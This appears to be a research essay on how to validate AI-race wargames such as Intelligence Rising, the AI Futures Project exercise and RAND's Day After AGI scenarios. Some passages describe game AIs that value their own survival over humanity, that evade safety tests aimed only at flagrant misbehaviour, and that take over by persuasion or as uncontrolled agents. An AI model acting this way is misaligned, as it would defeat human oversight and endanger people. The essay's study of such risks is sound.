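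Closer agreement between the game and the model would not have been strong evidence that the model was accurate, either. The designers derived the game from the model, so both could contain the same mistakes. An AI race game and a program based on it would have the same weakness.

### Recording play and swapping players for code

In the eleven simulations that Guyot and Honiden ran, each player used a computer to control one agent and could interact with the other players only through that agent. The computers recorded every action and message, so in the debriefing organisers could show players exactly what they had done and ask them to comment. They didn't have to rely on memory or on a video camera that might miss part of a negotiation.

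Software can also restrict players so much that they cannot contradict the model. Guyot and Honiden avoided this by breaking interactions down into basic actions. In a game about the Mexican coffee market, players could send money, coffee or text messages, and combine these. The designers had expected producers to form coalitions in certain ways. Some players began to act as traders instead, which worked better, and the designers would have missed this if players could only choose from a menu of ready-made coalitions.

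A log still doesn't record why people act, so in some games Guyot and Honiden added a program that suggested moves and asked players why when they ignored its advice. The players explained their strategies better afterwards, but they also thought the suggestions came from the organisers, so the program may have influenced the behaviour it was meant to record.

In the example turn of Intelligence Rising, a log like this would contain both the company's promise to wait for safety tests and its secret order to press ahead. It would also need to include the facilitator's reasons, so that a modeller could see why the theft of the model weights succeeded.

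A model of a game can also provide a baseline. The Computational Model Library's *Oussa Pañn* (2026) is an agent-based version of a role-playing game about shellfish harvesters. Its uses include checking the game's records for inconsistencies and comparing real players with agents that decide at random. If random agents exhaust the shellfish as quickly as people do, the players' choices can't be the main cause. Similarly, if random teams in an AI race game reach the top of the technology tree as fast as real teams, the speed of the race comes from the design of the tree.

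Some modellers want to go further and make human players and code interchangeable. Cormas, a modelling platform that companion modellers have used since the late 1990s, already lets people make some decisions in a simulation while the computer makes others. *Cormas*, an earlier account of the platform, calls this hybrid agent simulation. In *Gamifying Agent-Based Models in Cormas*, Kupusovic, Zaitsev and colleagues proposed an extension in 2025 that could make any Cormas model playable and let any game run as a simulation. They are developing it with Planet-C, a game in which households send harvesters into fields and park managers protect some of the fields for nesting birds. Players would make their moves on smartphones. The prototype can collect and pass on these moves, but the link to the simulation is unfinished.

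If it works, researchers could test the rules more demandingly by replacing one park manager with code, leaving the other players in place, and seeing whether the game goes differently. This is harder than matching percentages because the code would have to cope with people who react to it, bargain with it and perhaps exploit it.

### Documenting games and models

Other researchers can check such work only if they know how the game and the model fit together. *GAM on! Six ways to explore social complexity* (Szczepanska, Antosz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 studies that combined the two. Many did not state a purpose or a research question, and reasons for design choices were missing or unstructured. Modellers have standard formats for describing agent-based models, but the review found none for games.

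One proposed form for studies that combine a game with a model has 31 items in four parts, covering the study in general, the combination, the game and the model. Researchers first say which of six designs they used. The game may come before or after the model, and the two may or may not represent the same real situation, which gives four designs. In the fifth, the model calculates the consequences of moves during play, and in the sixth, the game and the model are a single program.

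Later items cover how the organisers chose the players, what data they collected during and after play, and, if they held no debriefing, why not. The form also covers exactly what information passed between the game and the model, and what each added that nobody would have known otherwise. Answering the item about information would have drawn attention to the scoring table in the disaster study.

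Szczepanska and colleagues call the form a first attempt. It has no item specifically about who adjudicated and how, or about what the researchers predicted before play, and both gaps matter for AI race games. Without a dated prediction, readers can't tell a prediction test from a result test.

### A future with no observed outcomes

*Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) observes that validation is fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but military planners often have to work without them. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) calls a model "bad" if it conflicts with data, is grossly implausible in some respect, or is conjectural because the data can't settle the matter. Hodges puts most models of combat in this category. Any model of takeoff is at least conjectural, so it belongs there too.

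Experts can still apply the recognition test to a takeoff model, but only to parts of it. An engineer can judge whether a company could move all its researchers to a new project within a month, and a diplomat can judge whether a government would accept a particular kind of inspection. Neither has negotiated while AI systems improve themselves. If they accept the model, its users can say that people with relevant experience found no mistakes in the parts they know.

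Researchers can carry out the full rule test if they compare the code with what players do. A model that passes can stand in for similar players in further runs of the same game. To apply its rules to real governments, researchers would also need evidence that officials decide in office as they do in the game. Officials can't check a game about superintelligence against experience, as the dairy farmers could check theirs against their own cows.

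The model's results can be compared with other runs of the game, and parts of the model can be checked against historical records, such as how long companies take to catch up with a rival's product or how governments have responded to new weapons. Matching these records would be a reason to prefer one model to another, but it would not validate the model's account of takeoff, where the same processes might interact faster than they have in the past.

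Researchers could test a model by predicting new runs of a game. If organisers plan twenty runs, researchers could infer the teams' decision rules from the first fourteen, write down predictions for the last six, and check whether these are more accurate than assuming either that teams act at random or that they repeat their previous move. Success with new players would show that the model can predict how similar people play this game. Experiments that vary a wargame's rules could then test whether the model also predicts the effect of a change. Researchers could also use it to predict real decisions in the coming months, such as whether a company will delay a release after a rival's announcement. Those predictions would test the model's account of the race before takeoff, but not of takeoff itself.

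None of this would justify assigning a probability to a real takeoff ending well or badly. But Hodges shows that a model can support some conclusions without passing any test against outcomes. His six legitimate uses include organising data, training people, prompting them to question their assumptions, and arguing from an easier case to a harder one. As an example of the last, a colleague of his defended a combat simulation called JANUS by arguing that exotic new weapons would perform better in it than in real combat. The army therefore had reason to reject a weapon that failed in JANUS, though success there was no reason to buy it.

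A designer could use an AI race game in the same way by making an agreement as easy to keep as possible, with inspections that never fail and no way to hide a data centre. If teams still broke it run after run, the agreement would seem unlikely to hold in reality, where cheating is easier. But this inference works only if the agreement is easier to keep in the game in every respect that matters. Players lose nothing when a simulated agreement collapses, so they may break it more readily than a government that would face the consequences.

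## Facilitators' records: 43 runs of Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams rarely agree to develop the most advanced AI slowly or jointly, and when they do, at least one of them usually cheats. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report this as one of many recurring patterns in 43 runs of the game. The players included people who work in AI development and governance, so the record deserves attention. But a game's rules can produce a pattern almost by themselves, so readers need to know how this game works before they can judge whether the broken agreements are evidence about governments or only about the game.

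### How a run works

The game began in 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which "did not end well", according to CSER's page *Intelligence Rising*. For the next two years the game had almost no fixed rules. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, explain that players took any action they could think of and the results depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. The designers then added more structure and moved the game online during the pandemic. All 43 runs followed the rules of this online version, even those played in person.

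*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the game, lists the four teams as the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Microsoft and Baidu have also featured in the game. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour, and a run usually has four to six turns.

Each team has three power scores: soft power for persuasion and influence, hard power for military force, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. Each turn, the team takes two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. It must also assign all its researchers, called "talent" in the game, and may keep their work secret. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a five or six counts as a success.

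In the 2020 version, each unit of talent on a research project earned one die. If one successful die is enough, a project with one unit succeeds a third of the time and one with three units 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). This helps explain why teams put so much effort into recruiting researchers, one of the patterns Gruetzemacher and colleagues list.

The technology tree has two lanes with four levels each. One lane covers language and modelling the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. Advances bring rewards. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds a unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. Advances also bring "concerns", which are harms that players can try to reduce. Unaddressed concerns lower global stability,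 a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10.

Radically transformative AI is at the top of the tree. It can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, or a broad set of specialised AI services. A team wins by developing either form safely, or by keeping its budget or one of its three powers three points above the next highest team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

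In almost all runs, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy such a system the option of waiting. A team that goes ahead rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. Facilitators have differed in how they decide the degree of safety, so the odds depend partly on who leads the run.

### How three people compiled the record

The 43 runs took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. Avin led 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they led together. All three helped create the game and co-wrote the study.

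The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each run, describing the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They completed it for 17 runs, or 40%. For about a quarter of the runs, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Much of the record therefore relies on memory, and the earliest runs took place nearly four years before the last.

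To collect these memories, Alexander Saeri, an author who had not led any of the runs, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The three then separately wrote down what policymakers needed to know about AI, what had recurred in play, and how their own views had changed. In a joint session led by Saeri, they sorted their notes into clusters, twelve of them about recurring behaviour. (Their impressions of how play changed people's beliefs need checking against surveys.)

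Because the three wrote separately, one person's memory didn't immediately shape the others'. But they acknowledge that they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. People also tend to remember dramatic events better, so a facilitator is more likely to recall a run in which someone used nuclear weapons than one in which a treaty held.

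The study gives few counts and mostly describes frequency in phrases such as "quite a few games". The table below stays close to that wording. Its last column shows the rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues list beside each pattern.

| Pattern | How often | Rules listed beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams form national blocs | The usual arrangement | The choice of two governments and companies from the same two countries |
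| Teams spy, steal research and deceive each other | Deception in most runs | Cyber power, secret actions, research progress, win conditions |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Quite a few runs | Win conditions and the three powers |
| Teams break agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly | Common in the few runs with such an agreement | An optional "defection check" |
| Companies neglect safety until the end | No frequency given | Win conditions, research progress, safety roll |
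| Slow policy lowers global stability | Nearly always | The global stability score |
| A change of party in the White House disrupts American policy | Usually, if the presidency passes to a Republican | Scheduled American elections |

They report the refusal to delay deployment in the text, not as a separate row in their list. It is closest to the neglect of safety.

### Which patterns the rules produce

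A game with two American and two Chinese teams encourages the players to form two blocs. It has no European government that could mediate and no start-up that could sell to both sides. The designers tried other actors in the early free-form runs and found that those without advanced AI research or the authority to govern it rarely changed the outcome. That is a reason to leave them out, but it isn't independent evidence that they are unimportant, because the facilitator decided what they could achieve.

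Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together around one table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American company teams needed more persuasion to cooperate with their government and acted behind its back much more often. This is good evidence of how the players imagined the two countries. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and facilitators noticed that many were much less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones.

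The rulings reinforced the difference. When an American government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often gives China an advantage. They may be right about the two political systems, but the extra checks rest on an assumption about those systems, and they would make nationalisation harder for the American team whatever the players believed.

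Espionage also combines players' choices with the game's rules. The theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across the runs. Players decided to attempt it, but their cyber scores, the dice and the facilitator's judgement determined whether it worked. Sometimes several teams pooled their cyber power to defend a laboratory and still lost its secrets because of a dice roll. The number of attempts is therefore evidence about players, while the number of successes is mainly evidence about the rules. The rewards matter too, because a theft on the last turn can bring a team level with a rival that spent the whole run on research.

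The win conditions give both leading and trailing teams a reason to attack. Suppose one team has 6 points of hard power and its nearest rival has 4. The leader needs a gap of three, so destroying one of the rival's points brings it as close to winning as gaining one of its own. A team that is behind in research also has a reason to attack, because under the rules it gains nothing when a rival develops radically transformative AI safely.

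The facilitators think these attacks happen because a government that falls behind sees the other side's AI as a threat to its existence, unless a treaty already guarantees its autonomy. This explanation is plausible, and both causes could contribute in the same run. The study can't separate them because it doesn't compare runs with different win conditions.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call the game "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly", and say that duplicity is to be expected in such a game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss. Intelligence Rising does not strictly fit this definition, because an unsafe deployment defeats everyone, but the contest for a three-point lead does, and so does much of the competition for researchers. Players who deceive each other under these rules may be responding sensibly to the scoring, and they might behave differently if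 two teams could win by cooperating.

When parties make an agreement, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or try to defect, and makes defection harder the more effort the parties put into verification. Usually at least one party defects. This can happen even when each party is usually honest. If each of four parties has an independent 80% chance of keeping its word, all four do so only 41% of the time.

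The question may also prompt cheating by some players who would not otherwise have thought of it. Real governments can think of cheating without help, so the check isn't unrealistic. But an organiser who wants to know how often players cheat should also hold runs in which nobody asks and a team must spend one of its two actions to break the agreement.

Elections are a clearer case of a result built into the rules. Every two turns, the facilitator rolls dice for an American presidential election, taking account of unemployment, foreign interference and other circumstances, while China has no comparable event. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that American policy was disrupted and China was more predictable. Players chose how a new president would behave, and their portrayals varied a lot, but the designers decided that only the American side would face regular interruptions. In Axios' *Seeing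 the future of AI*, a news report from March 2025, Gruetzemacher described AI races as "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and saw the same thing happening in reality. That resemblance is a reason to include elections in the game, but the sensitivity can't count as a discovery made by playing, because the rules partly built it in.

In around a third of the most recent runs, competition over computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and the Chinese team seized factories there. Such disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. This finding depends on the facilitators' assumption that a planned Taiwanese-owned factory in the United States would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027. They later noted that it might not be ready until 2028, and they concede that a real disruption could be worse than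 their runs suggested.

### A race with the speed set in advance

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with, unless governments act early through regulation or foresight. This is one of the largest effects of their design, and in most runs the companies did outpace the governments. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unresolved concerns and hostile actions between the United States and China.

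The designers wrote the tendency for companies to outpace regulators into the rules, so its appearance in these games is not a discovery. They left open whether government players would act early enough to prevent it. These players mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or pursuing radically transformative AI. That is a finding about the players, although they had few chances to do better. The two governments had four policy actions a turn between them, and they used many of these on elections, espionage and rivalry with each other.

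The same caution applies to an earlier pattern. Avin and colleagues observed in 2020 that in almost all runs, players kept putting all their research resources into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Under the rules in the slides, a team can't leave its researchers idle, which makes stopping awkward, though it can move them to safety or new products.

The designers also made AI progress faster than in their own median forecasts, so that players would come away thinking that AI might advance sooner than they had expected. The faster pace also let the story reach radically transformative AI within about a decade, so it could still feature familiar countries and disputes. Avin and colleagues listed the faster pace as a limitation in 2020 and told players about it in every debriefing.

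Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they had meant the order of advances in the technology tree to be fairly accurate but had never tried to persuade anyone that the speed was. By 2024, they found to their "chagrin" that the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than the forecasts.

This should make critics slower to dismiss a game because its timeline looks extreme, but it is weaker support for the rest of the game. The designers chose the speed for teaching, not as a forecast, so they can't claim much credit for predicting it. The game could also have the right speed and still be wrong about how governments respond or how often thefts succeed. And the comparison ends in 2024, when no company had reached the top level of the tree, where the attacks and safety rolls matter most.

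Some of the game's other assumptions aged less well. It focused on large companies, but the designers acknowledge that start-ups were producing the most innovative AI by 2024. Facilitators could introduce a start-up as a sudden event, but no team played it and it had no continuing part in the story. The designers also describe the rise of companies that release their models openly as expected but difficult to simulate. Such releases could make espionage much less important, because rivals could get the models without stealing them.

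### Several deployments, several rolls

Two or more teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system proves unsafe. If k teams deploy and each system is safe with probability p, the chance of a good ending is therefore pᵏ.

| Chance that each system is safe | One team | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
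|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

These probabilities are illustrative, because the study doesn't give the odds. If three teams each have a system that is safe with probability 0.8, the chance of a good outcome is about even, although each team could truthfully claim that its own system was probably safe. To bring that chance back to 0.8, each system would need to be safe with probability 0.93.

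Under the formula, stealing and deploying a rival's model also lowers the chance of a good end, even if neither team cuts corners and there is no military response. Suppose an American company is about to deploy alone, with an 80% chance of safety, and the Chinese government steals its model and deploys it too. If the two rolls have the same odds, the chance of a good end falls from 0.80 to 0.64.

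Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the results are independent, as they are when teams roll separate dice. Real systems might share flaws. A stolen copy would probably have most of the original's faults, and companies that rely on the same safety research could make the same mistake. At the extreme, if all the systems were safe or unsafe together, the chance of a good end would stay at 0.8 however many teams deployed. Separate rolls therefore make a race with several finishers look more dangerous than it would be if the risks were shared. They could also understate the danger, because each additional competitor in a real race might lead everyone to spend less time on safety, which would reduce p.

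### Why nobody waited

According to the facilitators' records, no team in the 43 runs delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though at least one team championed AI safety in almost every run. Companies spent a lot of time persuading others that safety mattered, and many players also cared about it in their own lives.

If teams choose to delay in a fixed share q of runs, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent runs is (1 − q)⁴³. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 6.7%, so if no delays were recorded, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 7%.

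This bound is too low because not every run reached the decision. A few ended early when one team gained a decisive advantage, and the facilitator did not always offer the choice. Counting only 35 runs raises the bound to about 8%. If only the 17 runs with a completed form are counted, since a delay in one of the others might have been forgotten, it rises to 16%.

The bigger problem is that the runs weren't independent. Three people led them all and regularly discussed their experiences. If one of them made waiting sound like surrender, this would affect up to 20 runs. The players also came from overlapping circles. Organisers recruited them by word of mouth, mostly through groups already interested in AI strategy and risk, and university courses ran the game repeatedly. Players may have learned from friends or earlier participants what people usually do at the end.

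In similar cases, survey statisticians usually divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike the observations within a group are. Here a group is the set of runs led by one facilitator, about 14 if each run is counted once. If ρ is 0.2, a moderate value chosen for illustration, the 43 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the upper bound becomes 22%. The true value of ρ cannot be estimated from this record because every run had the same result.

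All these figures apply only to this game and to players like these, so they don't estimate how often a real company would delay. The calculation doesn't cover runs with different win conditions or with players from a regulator's office.

The rules also give teams a strong reason not to wait. Suppose three teams can deploy on the final turn, each with an 80% chance of safety. If all three deploy, the world has a 51% chance of a good end. If one holds back, that chance rises to 64%, but that team gives up its chance to win by deploying.

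Waiting can be a mistake even for a team that is alone in the lead. Suppose another turn of safety work would raise its chance of success from 80% to 95%. The team still does better by deploying at once if there is more than about a 16% chance that, before its next turn, a rival deploys, a theft destroys its lead or the session ends. Real companies also face rivals and theft, but they don't have the game's four-hour limit.

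Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before the top level of the tree frequently led to better outcomes, though they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. Players were therefore willing to pause while they still had turns ahead of them, but in these 43 runs they never held back a finished system. One reasonable hypothesis is that races go better when agreements take effect early. However, the teams that paused early may also have been more cooperative from the beginning, and their runs might have ended better anyway.

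### The players and the authors

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede most of the weaknesses in their evidence. The same three people designed the game, led the runs, supplied the recollections and helped write the study, and they were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They admit that they steered the stories, both explicitly and implicitly. They were paid for some of the runs, but roughly half were unpaid and they often gave up their fee for others.

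They describe the players as mostly younger, better educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America. Of the 43 runs, 21 took place in Britain and only one in Asia, and eight were held entirely online. All five conference runs were at events of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has a strong interest in AI risk. Going by the dates in the study's appendix, 27 runs took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when players generally knew less about AI risk than later groups did.

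The players' knowledge was still an advantage. At least 39 runs included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in at least 10 they made up more than half of the group. Such players can recognise an implausible technical plan or a regulation that no company would obey. They are less likely to know how a Chinese minister or an American president would respond to either.

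The game's purpose is another source of bias. CSER lists three functions for the game, and the first, ahead of studying how people think about AI, is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. A facilitator with that aim has a reason to let a crisis grow. Even an honest facilitator could do so, because many rulings are close calls and a small preference for the more instructive result can add up over six turns.

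Axios therefore went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The designers already shared that alarm when they wrote the rules, so the 43 runs could not test it independently. A fairer reading is that the runs show in detail how a dangerous race could unfold if the designers' assumptions hold. For example, companies call for safety while neglecting it, one bloc leads in research while the other leads in hacking, a late theft removes the leader's advantage, and hurried negotiations then fail. Each step has a recognisable motive, and officials can ask whether they have a plan for it.

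The record also supports preparing with secure laboratories, working inspections and agreements made long before the final stage, because these address failures that recurred under several facilitators and with different groups. None of these measures requires knowing how probable the failures are. But the claims that China would behave more responsibly than the United States, or that chip shortages would only slow AI down, rest on particular portrayals and rulings, and a government should not base policy on them without other evidence.

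Better records would make future runs more useful. After every run, a facilitator could note whether each team could have delayed, what odds of safety it faced, how many turns it expected to have left and what reason it gave for its choice. Organisers could also change one rule at a time. For example, they could let teams share a win when a rival deploys safely under a treaty, so that players no longer have to choose between winning and waiting. If teams still refused to wait, the win conditions would be a much less likely explanation for their refusal.

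## Exercise reports: superintelligence and crisis scenarios

In Intelligence Rising, teams often reach the most advanced AI only on the last turn, which leaves no time to play out what happens next. Two other series of exercises begin later in the development of AI. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the AI 2027 scenario, starts its players months before superintelligence and lets them decide what happens. RAND puts officials and analysts into a scripted AI crisis for two hours and notes what they ask for.

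### Starting with a superhuman coder

The first exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run it more than 30 times, with players who included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts at the April 2027 point in the AI 2027 scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI system that programs better than the best human programmers. China has stolen the system's weights and runs its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

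In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session with a dozen players, led by a member of the AI 2027 team. Two played the American president and chief of staff, and another represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. He ended up with a system that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil.

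Most runs end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments react too late and the leading company ends up with power. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how many runs had each outcome.

The team sets the start of the exercise in April 2027 because it considers this the last point in its scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene before a company automates research engineering, and that AI companies are unlikely to become secure enough to keep China out. People can reasonably dispute both forecasts, but players have to accept them. Players can't find out whether better security would have prevented the theft or whether an earlier treaty would have held, because the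 exercise begins when two rivals already have the same system.

The game also sets the pace of AI progress. As Adler explains, AI abilities grow at the speed forecast in AI 2027, so superintelligence arrives in most runs largely because it is scheduled to. The team has since written a scenario with a slower schedule, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not delayed it. Players do have some influence over who controls the AI, whether the rivals fight or negotiate, and whether anyone notices that the AI has goals of its own.

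Even the share of runs that the AI wins depends partly on the dice. Suppose the dice give the AI harmful goals in half of all runs, and players fail to contain it in 80% of those runs. The AI then wins 40% of the time. If the organisers lower the odds of harmful goals to a quarter, the AI wins 20% of the time, even though the players are no better at containing it.

Adler admits that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he did. Losing to an AI played by a human suggests that people would also lose to a cleverer one, but only if the human-played AI was the easier opponent. Hodges describes this kind of argument, from an easier case to a harder one. It may fail here because a facilitator may compensate for the human's weaker plans by letting the AI's hacking and persuasion succeed more often. Anyone making this argument therefore needs a record of how often the facilitator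 ruled in the AI's favour, and why.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

The team also runs variants, and one player has compared two of them. In the first, the American government was much more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The set-up resembled Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents as a recommendation, not a prediction.

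In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to leverage. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail, it can expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first variant, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't take the risk seriously.

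To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American leaders value a future they control at 100 points and expect a 90% chance of winning the race. If they put the risk of an AI takeover at 40%, racing is worth 54 points to them (100 × 0.9 × 0.6), so they gain from any reliable deal that leaves them more than 54% of the future. If they put the risk at 5%, racing is worth about 86 points. Any deal they would accept would then leave China less than 15%, which a government that refuses to live under American dominance would reject.

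In this example, the United States has the same lead in both cases, and only its leaders' fear of a takeover changes. The two runs can't show whether the lead or the fear mattered more, because when the organisers made China the cautious government, they also made the United States no longer cautious. To separate the two explanations, they would need a run in which both governments are worried and China proposes the pause.

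The runs may have differed in other ways too. The AI player drew the AI's goals at random, and in Optimal China those goals made it very power-seeking, within some ethical limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thought China could have played more aggressively. The Chinese team also had little time, because the session started about nine months before superintelligence.

Chance alone could produce the same pattern. If a pause succeeded in half of all runs regardless of which government was cautious, it would still succeed in the first variant and fail in the second a quarter of the time. The comparison therefore suggests a hypothesis about leverage, which organisers could test by repeating both variants with different players.

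Some ideas from Optimal China are useful whatever the result of such a test, because anyone can check the reasoning without playing the game. At one point, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which suddenly made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month. If strikes destroy 70 units, Taiwan's monthly production rises from 3% of the total to 10%. The player pointed out that a new AI design that needed a different type of chip could have a similar effect without any attack.

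The American companies' safety tests in that run missed the AI's power-seeking because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Engineers can check whether real tests have the same gap. The player's conclusion that an AI could take over by persuasion early in the game is much harder to check. Nobody at the table can demonstrate superhuman persuasion, so whether it succeeds depends on what the facilitator and the other players are willing to imagine. The player also doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive.

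A critic of the game objected that one to four AIs with different goals were too few, because the real world would have thousands or millions. Someone involved in the run replied that it did include many minor AIs, but that the five largest groups controlled around 90% of the computing power. They then invited the critic to join a game and design a variant. Companion modellers similarly ask stakeholders to correct a model, but here nobody has to revise the game or record the objection.

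### How independent are the runs?

The exercise and the team's scenarios have influenced each other. More than a dozen early exercises informed AI 2027, and the current exercise starts from a point in AI 2027. The website for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also lists tabletop exercises among the sources for Plan A. Using exercises to develop a scenario is sensible because players notice steps that don't make sense. But a later run that unfolds much like the scenario is weak evidence for it, since both come from the same people and assumptions.

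An adaptation by another organisation is a slightly better check. Sentient Futures, which works on the welfare of animals and other sentient beings in a future with advanced AI, played the original exercise once and then rewrote it around animal welfare. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a four-round, three-hour version in Warsaw, set in 2029 and centred on a Chinese programme of AI-run chicken farms. The organisers report that all their runs moved towards a conflict between the United States and China. In the Warsaw game, a short pause in AI development collapsed, and by the end China was stockpiling food for war.

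The game ended the same way with different players and a different theme, which suggests that the ending didn't depend on a few AI specialists. But the organisers had kept much of the original design, and they announced after the second round that American companies had built AGI. They later wished they had required more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race. The players may have escalated because the game gave them so many opportunities to. By contrast, only a few of the AI Futures Project's own runs end in a world war.

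The Warsaw run also depended on a few early decisions. The American government banned cultivated meat in the first round, which stalled the industry there for the rest of the game. The organisers called the effect devastating and drew lessons for campaigners from it. Another player might not have imposed the ban, and the lessons would have been different. The organisers warn that the game was only as good as the players' understanding of the people they represented, and most participants were animal advocates.

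### Rulings made in a hurry

The more freedom players have, the more a facilitator must decide, and some players think facilitators decide too quickly. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, discusses The Endgame, a similar game for about 40 people. A commenter who had played The Endgame for an hour and a half and the AI Futures exercise for over six hours thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each. In both, they wished they could trust the game master's responses to players' creative strategies, but these responses seemed limited by the need to improvise quickly.

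If a dozen players negotiate for 20 minutes of a 30-minute round, the facilitator has 10 minutes to decide the results, or 50 seconds per player. That may be enough for a familiar move such as a cyberattack, but it is much too short for an unusual treaty or a new way of monitoring chips. The facilitator then has to rely on what they already expect to happen. Rulings are therefore least reliable for the most original moves, even though finding such moves is one of the best reasons to play an open-ended game.

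The essay's main criticism of The Endgame is that only the game master's discretion limits what a team can do in a turn. A company can declare that it is releasing a new model, and players can't tell whether they may build a chip factory in Texas or, if so, whether they may also do something else that turn. Three players who represented the public complained for two rounds and then tried to overthrow the American government. The game ended before anyone decided whether they had succeeded. The designer proposes five resources to limit such moves: chip production, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money.

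With a budget like this, facilitators could settle routine moves by rule and save their time for unusual ones. Players could also question the prices, which is easier than questioning a judgement someone made in 50 seconds. The rules of the AI Futures exercise would be a natural starting point, and a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* has asked the team to publish them. Sentient Futures has shared the materials for its own version of the exercise, so other groups can examine and replay that one.

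### Two hours in the Situation Room

RAND's Day After AGI exercises give players much less freedom. Each takes two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 participants. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. After an expert briefing, the group discusses its aims and options and recommends a response. In a second turn, the group receives new information, which usually makes the crisis worse.

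The organisers write both turns in advance, so nobody works out whether a recommendation would have succeeded, and there is little adjudication in the sense used for Intelligence Rising. This keeps the exercise short and gives every group the same crisis, so the organisers can compare what different people say about it.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* why RAND chose this format. They think US policy on AGI will probably develop more in response to crises than in advance. The exercises are meant to find out what officials would try to understand in a crisis, what capabilities they would want and what plans they would need. If better policy could prevent most such crises, a game that starts with a crisis will tend to miss that. Some sessions partly correct for this by asking players at the end what someone could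 have done beforehand.

Rich Girven of RAND reported in autumn 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs with nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 13 players per two-hour run. If they all speak equally, each has less than ten minutes, even counting the time for briefings. Girven described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### Robot Insurgency

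In this scenario, a cyberattack takes over self-driving cars, drones, robots and systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

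RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players included former deputy secretaries and current officials from several departments, but most came from outside government.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
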